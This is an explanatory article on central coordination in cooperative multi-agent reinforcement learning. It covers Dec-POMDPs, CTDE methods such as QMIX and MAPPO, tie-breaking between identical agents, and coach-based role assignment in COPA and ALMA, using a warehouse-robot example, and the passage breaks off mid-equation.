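# Central coordination during execution in multi-agent teams: when it is needed and what it costs

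## Training together, acting apart: the basic arrangements

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. An agent is anything that takes in observations and picks actions, such as a warehouse robot, a unit in a computer game, or a program that schedules jobs on servers. During training, a learning algorithm adjusts the agents' behaviour. The trained agents then act without learning further, a phase called execution (many papers say "run time" or "test time").

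Designers often train a team in a simulator where everything is visible, then deploy it where each agent sees very little. They can have each agent act only on what it sees, or they can keep a coordinator, a component that watches the whole team during execution and sends its members instructions. A coordinator can react to things that no single agent notices, such as a new team member or a changed goal, but this makes the team depend on the coordinator and on the link to it.

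### Six robots and a narrow view

The example here is a team of six robots that fetch shelves in a warehouse. The *Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE)* page on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, documents a simulator of this kind. By default each robot observes only a 3×3 square centred on itself, where it can see the other robots' positions, which way they face, and whether a shelf is currently requested. A robot earns a reward of 1 for bringing a requested shelf to a goal location, and the simulator then draws a new request at random. The delivered shelf still has to go back to an empty spot. *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists each robot's five actions as doing nothing, moving forward, rotating left, rotating right, and picking up or dropping a shelf. The simulator can give rewards to individual robots or to the team, and this example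 uses team rewards.

Now suppose two robots approach the same requested shelf from opposite sides. When both are next to it, each sees the shelf but not the other robot, because the other robot is two squares away. One trip is wasted. Meanwhile, a request at the far end of the building may go unserved because no robot has been near enough to notice it. What should each robot be allowed to know while it is learning, and what while it is working?

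### The standard model

The usual formal model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In the version that Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, it has these parts:

- a set of *n* agents (the six robots);
- a set of states *s*, each a full description of the situation: every robot, every shelf, every request;
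- a set of actions for each agent, where one choice from every agent makes up the joint action **a** = (a₁, …, aₙ);
- a transition function T(s, **a**, s′), the probability that joint action **a** turns state s into s′;
- one reward R(s, **a**), the same for everybody;
- a set of observations for each agent, and a function O for the probability that the agents receive observations **o** = (o₁, …, oₙ) after joint action **a** has led to s′;
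- a horizon (the number of steps) or a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

At every step, all agents choose their actions at once, and the state s changes. Each agent then receives its own observation but not s, and the team receives one reward.

Each agent acts only on its local history hᵢ, the record of its own past actions and observations. Its policy πᵢ maps that history to an action, or to a probability πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) for each action. The team's joint policy is the product of the individual policies, π(**a** | **h**) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ), with the restriction that no factor contains another agent's history. The aim is to find the joint policy with the highest expected total reward.

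An agent's history matters to its decisions. A loaded robot that passes a requested shelf can't pick it up yet, so it has to remember where the shelf is. Amato warns that policies which react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history.

Dec-POMDPs are also very hard to solve exactly. With a finite horizon, finding the best policy for a single agent that sees the full state takes time polynomial in the size of the problem, but finding the best joint policy for a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, which in practice means doubly exponential time in the worst case. Practical methods therefore aim for good policies, without a guarantee of finding the best one.

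### Who may condition on what

Researchers sort the methods by what the learning algorithm receives and by what the agents act on afterwards.

| Arrangement | What the learning algorithm receives | What determines an agent's action in execution |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised training and execution | One agent's own history, actions and observations, plus the shared reward | The agent's local history |
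| Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) | All agents' histories, actions and observations, the reward, and possibly the true state | The agent's local history |
| Centralised training and execution | All agents' histories, actions and observations, and the reward | One controller's choice, based on the joint history |

The top two rows have the same right-hand column because, once training is over, a CTDE robot and a robot that learned alone have exactly the same kind of input. Any difference between them lies in how good their policies are. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) builds the separation between training and execution into software. One module of its MARLKIT framework determines whether operations in each phase are centralised, and designers can swap that module without changing the scheduler.

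Fully decentralised learning is the only choice when there is no simulator or other central training phase. Its well-known difficulty is that each agent's environment includes the other agents, which keep changing as they learn. CTDE is the most common arrangement, though Amato notes that nobody seems to have defined it formally. Amato counts a method as CTDE if its learning uses central information or coordination that the agents lack during execution.

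### Why not let one controller do everything?

In centralised execution, one controller receives all six robots' observations and picks all six actions. This removes the information problem, because the team is in effect a single agent.

Central control becomes harder as the team grows because the controller must choose among joint actions. With five actions each, two robots have 5² = 25 joint actions, six have 5⁶ = 15,625, and ten have nearly ten million. A robot that chooses for itself compares only five. The controller's input grows in the same way, because it must account for every combination of the robots' histories. Amato counts the possible deterministic policies for a small case with four agents, four actions, five observations and ten steps. The number of decentralised joint policies has about 23.5 million digits, while the number of centralised policies has roughly 2 × 10²⁸ digits.

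Every decentralised policy is also one that a central controller could follow, so the best central policy is never worse than the best decentralised one and is often much better. The controller also doesn't have to check every combination of actions. The Multi-Agent Transformer, one of the methods Amato describes, picks actions one agent at a time, conditioning each choice on the earlier ones, so for six robots with five possible actions each it considers only 6 × 5 = 30 options. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II player, also controls all its units from one centralised agent.

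The exponential count is a serious obstacle, but engineers have ways around it, whereas the need for a communication link is harder to remove. Under centralised execution, every robot's next move depends on what all the others have just observed, and a robot that loses contact has no policy of its own to fall back on. Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also object that a central controller receives all the local observations but can still overlook local details that have no direct bearing on the team's goal.

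### How CTDE drops its central part

A trained central controller generally can't be split into six separate policies when each robot has only a partial view, because robot 1's part may depend on something only robot 4 has seen. Splitting would work if every robot saw the full state, since each could compute the joint action and carry out its own part. Most CTDE methods avoid the problem by giving each agent a policy over its local history from the start. Global information affects how training adjusts that policy but is never an input to it. QMIX and MAPPO, two of the best-known methods, use global information during training in different ways.

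**QMIX** learns values. Each robot has a network that takes its local history and gives a score Qᵢ to each of its five actions. During training a second network, the mixing network, combines the scores of the six chosen actions into one estimate Q of how well the team will do. The global state sets the weights of the mixing network. The essential constraint, as Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, state it, is

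∂Q / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i,

which QMIX enforces by keeping the mixing weights non-negative. The consequence is easy to check. If Q never falls when a robot's own score rises, then replacing any robot's action with its top-scoring one cannot lower Q. Do this for all six robots and the result is a joint action with the highest Q of all 15,625. Each robot can therefore find its part of the best joint action by comparing five numbers, without knowing what the others are doing. After training the designer can throw the mixing network away.

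"Best" here means best according to the learned Q, which may be wrong. Rashid and colleagues give an example in which two agents each choose A or B. The team earns 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. B is the better choice whatever the other agent does, and QMIX can represent these payoffs. If the 0 is changed to a 2, an agent should still choose B when its partner chooses B, but should choose A when its partner chooses A, and no monotonic mixture can represent those payoffs. The same problem arises whenever an agent's best action depends on what the others do at that step. It arises for the two robots on either side of one shelf, since each should take the shelf only if the other does not.

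**MAPPO** adjusts policies directly. Each robot has an actor, which is its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), and the team has one central critic, a network that estimates the reward still to come, V(**h**), from the joint history. After each step the algorithm computes the advantage,

A ≈ r + γV(**h′**) − V(**h**),

which measures how much better things went than the critic's estimate. A positive advantage makes the actions just taken more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. MAPPO also clips the ratio between new and old action probabilities, which limits how far one update can shift a policy. The critic's output is never an input to an actor. Delete the critic after training and the robots behave exactly as before.

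Giving the critic more central information does not always help. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) shows this with a standard puzzle in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and the agents can listen for it before they open one. A critic that receives only the true state has two values, one for each door the tiger could be behind. It gives the same value to agents that have heard the tiger ten times as to agents that have heard nothing, so listening appears worthless and the agents learn to open a door without listening. A critic that receives both the state and the agents' history avoids this error.

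The benefit of a central critic can also be small. On the standard benchmarks, Amato reports, MAPPO performs about as well as IPPO, a variant in which the critic uses only local histories, though a MAPPO critic with hand-picked inputs could beat both. (IPPO usually still shares one network among all agents during training, so it is not fully decentralised either.)

*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a team loses by acting without central coordination, using maintenance problems small enough for a near-optimal central solution. Four agents each maintained one component of a machine. When the machine needed all four components to run, the decentralised algorithms came within 0.3% of the central optimum on average. When it needed only one, the average loss was 10.3%,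 and the best algorithm still lost 6.3%. The second case is harder because whether a repair is worth paying for depends on the state of the other components and on what their agents do. The figures come from very small teams, and they combine losses from what the agents could not see with losses from what they failed to learn. Bhustali and colleagues emphasise the learning failures.

### Information, communication and direction

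Discussions of "central coordination" often conflate three things that a designer can supply separately. Information is what an agent can base its choice on. Communication is the passing of messages between agents. Direction means something outside the agent chooses what it should do.

In the warehouse, a ceiling camera supplies information by feeding every robot a live map, without any robot messaging another or receiving an order. If the robots instead radio the locations of requested shelves to their neighbours, they communicate, but each still has an incomplete picture and decides for itself. A dispatcher that sends robot 3 to the north aisle supplies direction, possibly without giving a reason.

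Enough communication can replace central information. If messages are instant, free and noiseless, it is optimal for the agents to share every observation at every step, and the Dec-POMDP then becomes a centralised problem, as Amato explains. Even then, the agents don't need a director, because each can apply its own policy to the pooled history and choose only its own action. They do still need a way to break ties. In an example from Bhustali and colleagues, left–left and right–right are equally good for two agents, but if each agent picks one of the two plans independently, they can end up with left–right. Joint training can set a convention in advance, or a director can choose a plan during execution.

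Lee and colleagues make a similar distinction between messages and direction, based on their content. Peers send each other local information, and each recipient has to work out what it needs from that information. A coordinator works this out for the whole team, then sends assignments that fit together.

In centralised execution, a coordinator has full information and directs every action of every agent. Lee and colleagues use "mixed execution" for a looser form of direction, in which a coordinator with a team-level view occasionally sends each agent a signal, such as a role or a subgoal, and the agent carries it out using its own observations. COPA, whose coordinator is called a "coach", works this way. Hybrid execution is a form of communication in which agents share observations over links whose reliability is unknown in advance and can range from zero to perfect, while each agent still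 chooses its own actions.

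## When a team needs global information while it acts

Before paying for a coordinator, an operator can first consider what the six warehouse robots would get wrong without one. Researchers describe three situations that cause trouble: identical agents must divide work that suits them all equally well, the team gains or loses a member, or the goal changes after training. The robots lack something different in each situation, and a cheaper mechanism than a coordinator can often provide it.

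### Ties between identical agents

Lee and colleagues use a small game to show how ties between equally good arrangements can lower a team's reward. N agents simultaneously choose one of N lanes each. An agent alone in its lane adds 1 to the team's reward, and an agent that shares a lane subtracts a collision penalty c. The team earns the maximum reward, N, when every agent has its own lane. Four agents can do this in 4! = 24 equally good ways, so nothing in the game favours any one of them.

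Suppose the agents have the same policy and nothing in their observations tells them apart. A policy that always picks lane 2 sends all four of them into lane 2, so they do better to choose at random. If each picks every lane with probability 1/N, an agent is alone when the other N − 1 agents all miss its lane. The probability of that is

q = (1 − 1/N)^(N−1).

The agent contributes 1 with probability q and −c otherwise, so the expected reward of the whole team is

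W = N[q − c(1 − q)].

For four agents and c = 1, q is (3/4)³ = 27/64, and W = 4 × (27/64 − 37/64) = −0.625. If each agent is assigned its own lane, the team earns 4.

If all agents choose lanes at random using the same probabilities, they can't do better than giving every lane an equal chance. When each agent picks a given lane with probability p, exactly one agent ends up there with probability Np(1 − p)^(N−1), which is highest at p = 1/N, so equal probabilities are best for every lane at once. Lee and colleagues reach the same policy differently, by proving that it is the only symmetric Nash equilibrium, meaning the only case in which all agents follow the same policy and none can raise the reward by changing its own choice alone. Larger teams do slightly worse per agent. As N grows, q falls towards 1/e, or about 0.37, so roughly 63% of the agents collide, and the average contribution is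 negative whenever c is above about 0.58.

These agents need some difference between them, which more information about the world would not provide. If all four could see the complete state, they would still see the same four empty lanes, follow the same policy and earn −0.625. Designers can add an ID number to each agent's input and train the team to use it, so that agent 1 takes lane 1, agent 2 takes lane 2, and so on. That team earns 4 with no coordinator. Lee and colleagues accept this, and base their argument for coordinators on assignments that have to change during execution. The −0.625 figure applies to anonymous agents and is weak evidence about CTDE teams in general, since those can have IDs or fixed roles.

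In game theory, Robert Aumann's concept of correlated equilibrium gives a general account of what a shared signal can add. A mediator draws a joint action from a known probability distribution and privately tells each player its own part. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player gains by ignoring the advice. In the lane game, the mediator could shuffle four lane numbers and deal one to each agent. No agent would gain by ignoring its number, because it would drive into an occupied lane. Each agent's lane is random, yet no two agents ever collide, whereas agents that chose lanes at random independently would sometimes collide.

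A mediator adds less for a team with one shared reward than for players whose interests conflict. The team's expected reward is an average over joint actions, so it can't exceed the reward of the best single joint action, and agents with names can agree on that action in advance. For players whose interests conflict, a mediator can produce average payoffs that no Nash equilibrium gives. Lee and colleagues use correlated equilibrium only as an analogy, since agents with one shared objective have no reason to defect. Their point is that a coordinator can change its signals as the situation changes, which matters only when the agents can't see the situation for themselves.

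A shared signal doesn't have to come from a coordinator either. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, give the example of two robots that agree beforehand to meet at one place if the sun shines and at another if it doesn't. Both robots can then see from the weather which plan to follow, without exchanging messages. A signal like this could settle a choice between "both go left" and "both go right", but not the lane game, because four identical agents that see the same weather still have no way to tell which of them should take lane 3.

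Agents that play repeatedly and remember what happened can end up in separate lanes on their own. Suppose an agent that finds itself alone keeps its lane, and the others choose again at random among the lanes that no lone agent holds. Four agents then need 3.1 rounds on average to reach a perfect arrangement, counting the first perfect round. If each agent notices only its own collisions, it has to choose again among all four lanes and will sometimes collide with an agent that had already settled, which raises the average to 8.9 rounds. Both procedures require each agent to have its own source of random numbers, because identical agents that share one will make the same move after every collision and never separate.

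For a tie that stays the same, a coordinator prevents a few bad rounds at the start. That may still be worthwhile if a collision breaks a robot, or if the suitable lanes keep changing and the agents have to begin again each time. In the warehouse, the usual solution would be a fixed convention that gives each robot its own area. Two robots then never head for the same shelf, but such a convention can't respond to anything its designers did not foresee. If every request comes from the north end, one robot is overworked while five stand idle.

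### A new or missing team member

To motivate COPA, the system with a "coach", Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Coach-Player Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Team Composition*, describe a team with a single task to do. Agent a has a skill level c_a and either performs the task (u_a = 1) or stays out (u_a = 0). The team's reward is

R = max(c_a u_a) + 1 − Σ u_a,

where the maximum and the sum run over all agents. The team earns the skill of the best agent that performs the task and loses 1 for every agent beyond the first. If nobody acts, the formula still gives 1, so an agent with a skill below 1 should never bother. Take three agents with skills 2, 3 and 5, and then let the team change.

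| Skills in the team | Who performs the task | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 | Nobody | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 2, 3, 5 | All three | 5 + 1 − 3 = 3 |
| 2, 3, 5 | Only the agent with skill 5 | 5 + 1 − 1 = 5 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7 | Only the agent with skill 5 | 5 + 1 − 1 = 5 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7 | The agents with skills 5 and 7 | 7 + 1 − 2 = 6 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7 | Only the agent with skill 7 | 7 + 1 − 1 = 7 |
| 2, 3 | Nobody | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 |
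| 2, 3 | Only the agent with skill 3 | 3 + 1 − 1 = 3 |

As long as the team stays the same, the three agents can learn the right behaviour without knowing each other's skills. Through trial and error, the agent with skill 5 learns to act and the others learn to stay out. When an agent with skill 7 joins, the agent with skill 5 should stay out too, but its own skill and observations have not changed.

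No fixed rule based on an agent's own skill works for all these teams. Under the rule "Act if your skill is at least 4", the right agent acts in the original team of three, but two agents act when the newcomer arrives, and none act when the agent with skill 5 leaves. A departure can lower the reward more than an arrival. If the others have learned to leave the task to the newcomer and it then drops out, the reward falls from 7 to 1, even though an agent with skill 5 is available.

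The agents could pass news of an arrival or departure from neighbour to neighbour, but Liu and colleagues point out that it generally takes d steps to reach everyone, where d is the number of links between the agent that arrived or left and the teammate farthest from it. If the four agents form a line, with the newcomer at one end and the agent with skill 5 at the other, d is 3. For three steps, the agent with skill 5 doesn't know that it should stop, and the newcomer doesn't know whether it is the best. The team earns 6 per step if the newcomer acts anyway and 5 if it waits, so it loses between 3 and 6 in total.

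A total loss of that size hardly matters if the team then stays together for a thousand steps, but if members come and go every four steps, the team spends most of its time acting on outdated information. Liu and colleagues conclude that global information is "sometimes also necessary for real-time coordination", and their example supports this for teams that change quickly relative to how fast messages travel.

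The delay comes from the shape of the network, so it doesn't show that the team needs a director. If the newcomer has a radio that reaches everyone, d falls to 1, whereas a coordinator needs two steps, one to receive the report and one to send out its signal. If each agent has an up-to-date list of who is in the team and how skilled they are, it can check whether it is at the top and act only if it is, with ID numbers to settle ties. In football, which Liu and colleagues also use as an example, a team may switch to a more defensive strategy when a player is sent off, and everyone can see the referee hold up the red card.

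The comparison is usually more complex than picking the largest number. With delivery vehicles that differ in load and range, the best plan depends on the whole fleet and all the destinations. An operator may well prefer to work out that plan once, in one place, for convenience and to save computation, but what the agents actually need is prompt information about their teammates.

### A changed goal

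Suppose the robots have been delivering shelves to a packing station at the north end of the warehouse, and at noon the operator closes it and opens one at the south end. The switch changes nothing in any robot's 3×3 view. A robot in the middle of the building has the same local history whether or not the switch has happened, but if it has, the robot should head south instead of north.

A team needs global information during execution when the best assignment depends on something the agents can't learn in time from their local histories. Let g be the hidden fact, such as which station is open, and let aᵢ*(g) be agent i's part in the best joint action when g holds. If every agent i can work out aᵢ*(g) from its history hᵢ, the agents can carry out the best plan on their own. If some agent has the same history under two possible facts g and g′ that require different actions from it, any action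 it takes will be wrong in at least one of the two cases.

The loss depends on how likely each case is and how much a mistake reduces the reward. Suppose each station is open half the time, and a delivery earns 1 at the open station and 0 at the closed one. A robot that can't tell which is open averages 0.5 per delivery, while one that knows averages 1. The information is therefore worth 0.5 per delivery, which the operator can compare with the resources needed to supply it. If the north station is open 99% of the time, always driving north already averages 0.99, so the information adds only 0.01.

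Whether the team needs outside information also depends on what its robots can observe. If robot 4 passes the closed station, it can message the others, and that may be enough. If no robot has been near either station, pooling all six histories won't help, and the information has to come from outside the team, in this case from the operator's system.

"In time" matters because agents often find out eventually. A robot that drives north, delivers a shelf and gets no reward has a different history from a robot whose delivery succeeded. It has wasted one trip, but it can drive south from then on. If all six robots see the team's reward, all of them may learn of the change from a single failed delivery. Similarly, in a lane game, an agent that suddenly starts colliding in a previously safe lane has evidence that something has changed.

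This workaround has limits. Agents in a Dec-POMDP do not necessarily observe the reward, and a real robot may receive none after training, so the designer has to build in some signal of success or failure. That signal may also be ambiguous. If the team's total drops from 6 to 5, the robots can tell that something is wrong but not which of them should change. The signal may also come too late, for example when a rescue team discovers that it has gone to the wrong building.

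Lee and colleagues go further and argue that fixed roles become outdated once the best assignment depends on a global state that no single agent observes, and that the team then can't reassign itself without a globally informed signal. This is right if nothing the agents experience afterwards reveals the state. It is too strong as a general rule, because an agent that doesn't observe the state directly can still infer it from later events or hear about it from a teammate.

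A small change to a problem can determine whether a team needs to share information while it acts. In an example that Goldman and Zilberstein analyse, two robots on a grid have to meet as soon as possible. Each knows its own position but not the other's, and a move sometimes fails, leaving the robot where it was. If there is only one meeting place, each robot can take its own quickest route there without knowing where the other is, and under the paper's assumptions this is the best the pair can do. If there are several and one robot keeps getting stuck, the pair might meet sooner by switching to a place nearer that robot, but its partner doesn't know about the delay and keeps heading for the original one. The robots can still plan separately for every meeting place and then commit to the best one, but this is optimal only if switching midway would never help.

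### What the theory proves

Economists have long studied who in an organisation should know what. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, proposed to study organisations scientifically by starting with a particularly simple kind, the team, whose members share one aim but have different information and make different decisions. Marschak and Roy Radner later developed the theory in a book. In their theory, a designer chooses and pays for the information structure, which is the rule that determines what each member observes in each state of the world. The net value of a telephone line or a head office is the best result the team can expect with it, minus the best result it can expect without it, minus its cost.

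Radner proved in 1962 that, for certain teams whose members each make one decision, a plan that no member can improve by changing its own part alone is the best plan for the team, provided the team's costs are smooth and strictly convex functions of those decisions. This result does not hold when agents choose lanes. If four agents choose uniformly at random, none of them can raise the expected reward alone, yet they average −0.625 out of a possible 4.

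Teams that act over many steps are harder to plan for. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best joint policy is NEXP-complete, even for two agents whose combined observations always determine the full state. This means no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case. Unlike many hardness results, this one doesn't depend on the unproven assumption that P and NP differ.

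The proof helps explain why missing information makes planning hard. It is easiest to follow in a shorter version from 2000, which Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) later posted online under the same title. They start from a puzzle about covering an n × n board with square tiles. One particular tile must go in the upper left corner, and rules specify which tiles may lie side by side and which may lie one above the other. The puzzle is to decide whether the whole board can be covered without breaking these rules.

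They turn this puzzle into a task for two agents:

1. The environment picks two squares of the board at random and reveals the first to agent 1 and the second to agent 2, one bit at a time.
2. Each agent names a tile for its own square, without knowing which square the other agent received.
3. The team gets 0 if the answers pass every check and −1 if they don't. If both agents received the same square, they must name the same tile. If the squares are neighbours, the two tiles must fit together. If agent 1 received the upper left corner, it must name the prescribed tile.

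Since neither agent knows the other's square, the pair can be sure of passing only if both answer from the same complete and correct plan of the board. They can earn an expected reward of 0 exactly when such a plan exists. For a board with 1,024 squares on each side, the environment reveals both positions in only 40 steps, but the plan has to cover more than a million squares. An agent that saw both positions could skip the plan and name any two tiles that pass the checks for that pair. Global information therefore lets a team respond to the situation that has come up, instead of having to agree in advance on consistent answers to every situation that might.

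*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) traces the extra difficulty to the lack of a common belief state. A belief state is a probability for each possible state of the world, given everything seen so far. A single controller with incomplete information can keep one belief state and base every decision on it. In a team, agents see different things and form different beliefs, so each agent must also account for what the others may believe.

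If messages are free, instant and complete, this extra difficulty disappears. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) classifies team problems by what the agents can see and what communication costs them. The table below combines its results with those of Bernstein and colleagues, for teams that act for a limited number of steps. Problems in P can be solved in polynomial time. PSPACE-complete problems can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, but the known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case.

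| What the agents can see | Messages are impossible or may cost something | Messages are free and complete |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the full state | P-complete | P-complete |
| Their observations together determine the state | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| Some of the state stays hidden even if they pool their observations | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Nobody observes anything | NP-complete | NP-complete |

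Free communication makes the problem easier only in the middle rows. The first and last rows have the same entry in both columns because agents have nothing useful to tell each other when they all know everything or when none of them knows anything.

Goldman and Zilberstein show that when sending messages reduces the team's reward, planning is as hard in the worst case as it is without communication, because the penalty may be so large that the agents never send any. The planner also has to decide when each agent should communicate, which depends on what the others don't yet know.

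These results concern the worst-case time needed to find the best plan before execution begins. They don't show that teams acting on local histories perform badly, so they are weaker evidence for the value of a coordinator than they may seem. The time for central planning is also polynomial only in the size of a description that lists every joint action in every state, and that list grows exponentially with the number of agents.

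### Why extra information can't hurt an ideal planner

Pynadath and Tambe also give a short proof that sharing every observation is optimal when communication is free. Suppose a team has some other arrangement, in which the robots report only the requested shelves they see, and this earns an expected reward K. Now let them share everything. From the full record, each robot can work out what the others would have reported under the old arrangement, disregard the rest, and do what it would have done before. If π′ is the old policy and m is the function that reduces a full record b to what the robot would have known, the new policy is simply

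π(b) = π′(m(b)).

The team still earns K, so its best policy with more information earns at least as much as its best policy with less. The same reasoning applies to a ceiling camera, a list of team members, or a broadcast of the current goal.

Goldman and Zilberstein show that if the agents' combined observations determine the state and every message has the same cost, exchanging raw observations is at least as good as using any other language. The alternatives they mention include instructions to a teammate, so an ideal team of this kind gains nothing from instructions once its members have shared their observations. The result no longer holds if shorter messages cost less. To save on communication, a robot might then send one coordinate instead of two, or a coordinator might reasonably send "take the north aisle" instead of a map of the warehouse.

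The proofs assume that sharing information carries no penalty, that messages arrive instantly and correctly, that agents remember everything, and that the planner finds the best policy for the available information. The last assumption in particular fails for trained agents, because a neural network has to learn which inputs to ignore and may not succeed. In a simulated rescue game, Liu and colleagues found that players with a full view did worse than players with a partial view. Players with a partial view and a coach did better than both.

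## Periodic role assignment by a central coordinator

In COPA (short for "coach and player"), which Liu and colleagues published in 2021, a coach sees the whole environment while each player sees only part of it. It is still a useful model of how a coordinator can steer agents without choosing their actions. In the warehouse, the six robots would be the players, and the coach would be a program that receives the position of every robot, shelf and request.

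### What the coach sends and what the players do with it

COPA repeats one cycle throughout execution. Its length, T, is the coordination period, which Liu and colleagues set to four steps by default.

1. At steps 0, T, 2T and so on, the coach receives the global state, including each agent's characteristics, such as its speed or its skill at a particular job.
2. A neural network turns this into a mean and a spread for each agent. COPA then draws the agent's strategy vector z from the normal distribution with that mean and spread.
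3. The coach sends each agent its own vector.
4. For T steps, each agent scores its possible actions using its local history, its own characteristics and the latest vector, and takes the action with the top score.

With T = 4, a vector that arrives at step 8 influences the actions at steps 8, 9, 10 and 11. The vector is a list of numbers whose effect is learned in training rather than chosen by the designer. One vector might come to have roughly the effect of "serve the north aisle". Because the robot combines the vector with what it sees, the same vector can make it turn left at one corner and pick up a shelf at the next.

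An ordinary neural network needs an input of fixed length, which is awkward if a seventh robot may arrive. COPA therefore represents the situation as a list of entities (agents and other objects), each with its own features, and uses attention layers to condense the list. For each agent, an attention layer gives every entity j a relevance score sⱼ and converts the scores into weights:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ).

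The layer's output is a weighted average of the entities' features. Three entities with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a fourth entity with a score of 2 appears, the weights become 0.40, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.40, but the output stays the same length and the network needs no new parameters. In the players' layer, a mask removes the entities the agent can't see. The coach has a separate attention layer that covers all entities. Attention lets COPA run with a team of a new size, but doesn't guarantee that the team will do well.

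### How the coach learns

Nobody gives the coach examples of good strategies. It learns from the team's reward at the same time as the players, through an extended version of QMIX. For each step in its stored experience, the algorithm reduces the squared error in its estimate of the team value Q:

L = [r + γ max Q̄(**h′**, **a′** | **z′**) − Q(**h**, **a** | **z**)]².

Here r is the reward, and **z** and **z′** contain the vectors in use at this step and the next. The maximum is over the next joint action **a′**. Q̄ is computed with an older copy of the networks so that the target doesn't change at every update. If the reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and the best next value is 10, the target is 10.9. If the current estimate is 9, the update raises it toward 10.9.

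The strategy vectors are inputs to Q, so the correction passes through the players' networks into the coach's. One update can change both how a robot responds to a vector and which vector the coach sends. Liu and colleagues also vary the team during training, so the coach has to learn strategies for different combinations of agents.

Early in training, the players' scores may barely depend on **z**. Changing **z** then barely changes the error, so the coach gets almost no information about which vectors would help.

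### Making a strategy recognisable from behaviour

Liu and colleagues add a second training objective, based on the idea that an agent's later behaviour should reveal which strategy it received. They measure this with mutual information, the amount by which observing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

Suppose that in a given state the coach sends a robot the message "north" or "south" with equal probability. An observer who knows the state but not the message has one bit of uncertainty about the message. If the robot ignores the message, the observer learns nothing about it from watching the robot, and the mutual information between message and action is 0 bits. If the robot always follows the message, the mutual information is 1 bit, and if it does so nine times out of ten, the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

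For neural networks, the exact calculation requires the true probability of each strategy given the behaviour that followed, which is unknown. COPA trains a decoder q to estimate it from the state s in which the coach chose the strategy and from ζ, the agent's observations and actions until the next signal is due. This gives a lower bound:

mutual information ≥ E[log q(z | ζ, s)] + H(z | s).

H(z | s), the entropy of the coach's choice, measures how unpredictable that choice is to someone who knows the state. The gap between the two sides is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the decoder's estimates are from the true probabilities. It can't be negative, so a bad decoder can lead to an underestimate of the mutual information but never an overestimate. For the robot that complies nine times out of ten, a perfect decoder gives −0.47 + 1 = 0.53 bits, while a decoder that always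 assigns probability 0.5 to each choice gives −1 + 1 = 0.

The added loss is −λ₁E[log q(z | ζ, s)] − λ₂H(z | s). In two of the three test environments, λ₁ is 0.001 and λ₂ is 0.0001.

Recognisable strategies matter because each vector has to be useful for several steps. A vector that amounted to "turn left now" would be out of date after one move and would leave little trace in the robot's later behaviour. One that amounted to "serve the north aisle" could guide four different moves. The decoder combines a separate estimate from each step, so it can recover a strategy more easily when the robot's behaviour reflects it throughout the period than when it shows only at the start.

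However, the objective doesn't guarantee useful strategies. A robot that circled clockwise for "north" and anticlockwise for "south" would be easy to decode but would deliver nothing, so the team reward has to rule out such codes. The decoder also sees the state, and may be able to guess much of the vector from that alone. The entropy term counteracts this by rewarding the coach for varying its choices. Liu and colleagues write the added loss as a function of only the coach's and the decoder's parameters. On that reading, the loss pushes the coach towards signals that match how the players behave, while the players still learn only from the reward. In the resource-collection task, COPA did better with this objective than without it.

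After training, the designer can discard the decoder and the mixing network but has to keep the coach. Liu and colleagues admit in a footnote that, "rigorously speaking", their players violate the CTDE principle because they occasionally receive global information, but add that the players still execute independently with local views. The players do select their own actions, but the information they act on is no longer purely local. Two players with identical histories can act differently because the coach has seen something that neither of them has.

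### Dividing a task into separate jobs

COPA's coach makes up for the players' limited view. *ALMA* (Iqbal, Costales and Sha, 2022) uses a coordinator mainly to break a large problem into smaller ones. In its example of a city with several fires, someone must decide which firefighters go where, but the firefighters at one building can ignore the other buildings.

During execution, ALMA's high-level policy receives the global state and assigns each agent one subtask. It reassigns them every five steps in SaveTheCity, a grid world where agents put out fires and repair buildings, and every three steps in StarCraft battles against two or three enemy armies. One StarCraft game shows why reassignment is useful. The policy first sent most units against one army and a single unit against each of the other two. About 40 steps later, one of the lone defenders had died and the main fight was nearly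 over, so the policy moved another unit to replace the dead defender.

With m subtasks and n agents, there are mⁿ possible allocations. The largest case in SaveTheCity has five agents and six buildings, which gives 6⁵ = 7,776 allocations. ALMA uses a proposal network to generate 32 candidates and a value network to pick the best, rather than scoring every allocation. The proposal network builds each candidate one agent at a time, so each assignment can depend on the earlier ones.

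Each agent then sees only its own subtask and the teammates who share it. ALMA hides the rest on purpose, and performance fell sharply when Iqbal and colleagues removed this mask. Similarly, a wider view made the players worse in COPA's rescue game. Iqbal and colleagues do not test settings where agents' views are seriously limited, so ALMA's success provides little evidence about whether a coordinator can compensate for missing information.

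The method assumes that subtasks are independent: what happens in one, and the reward for it, depends only on the agents working on it. In symbols, the transition probability splits into one factor per subtask,

P(s′ | s, **a**) = Π Pᵢ(sᵢ′ | sᵢ, **a**ᵢ),

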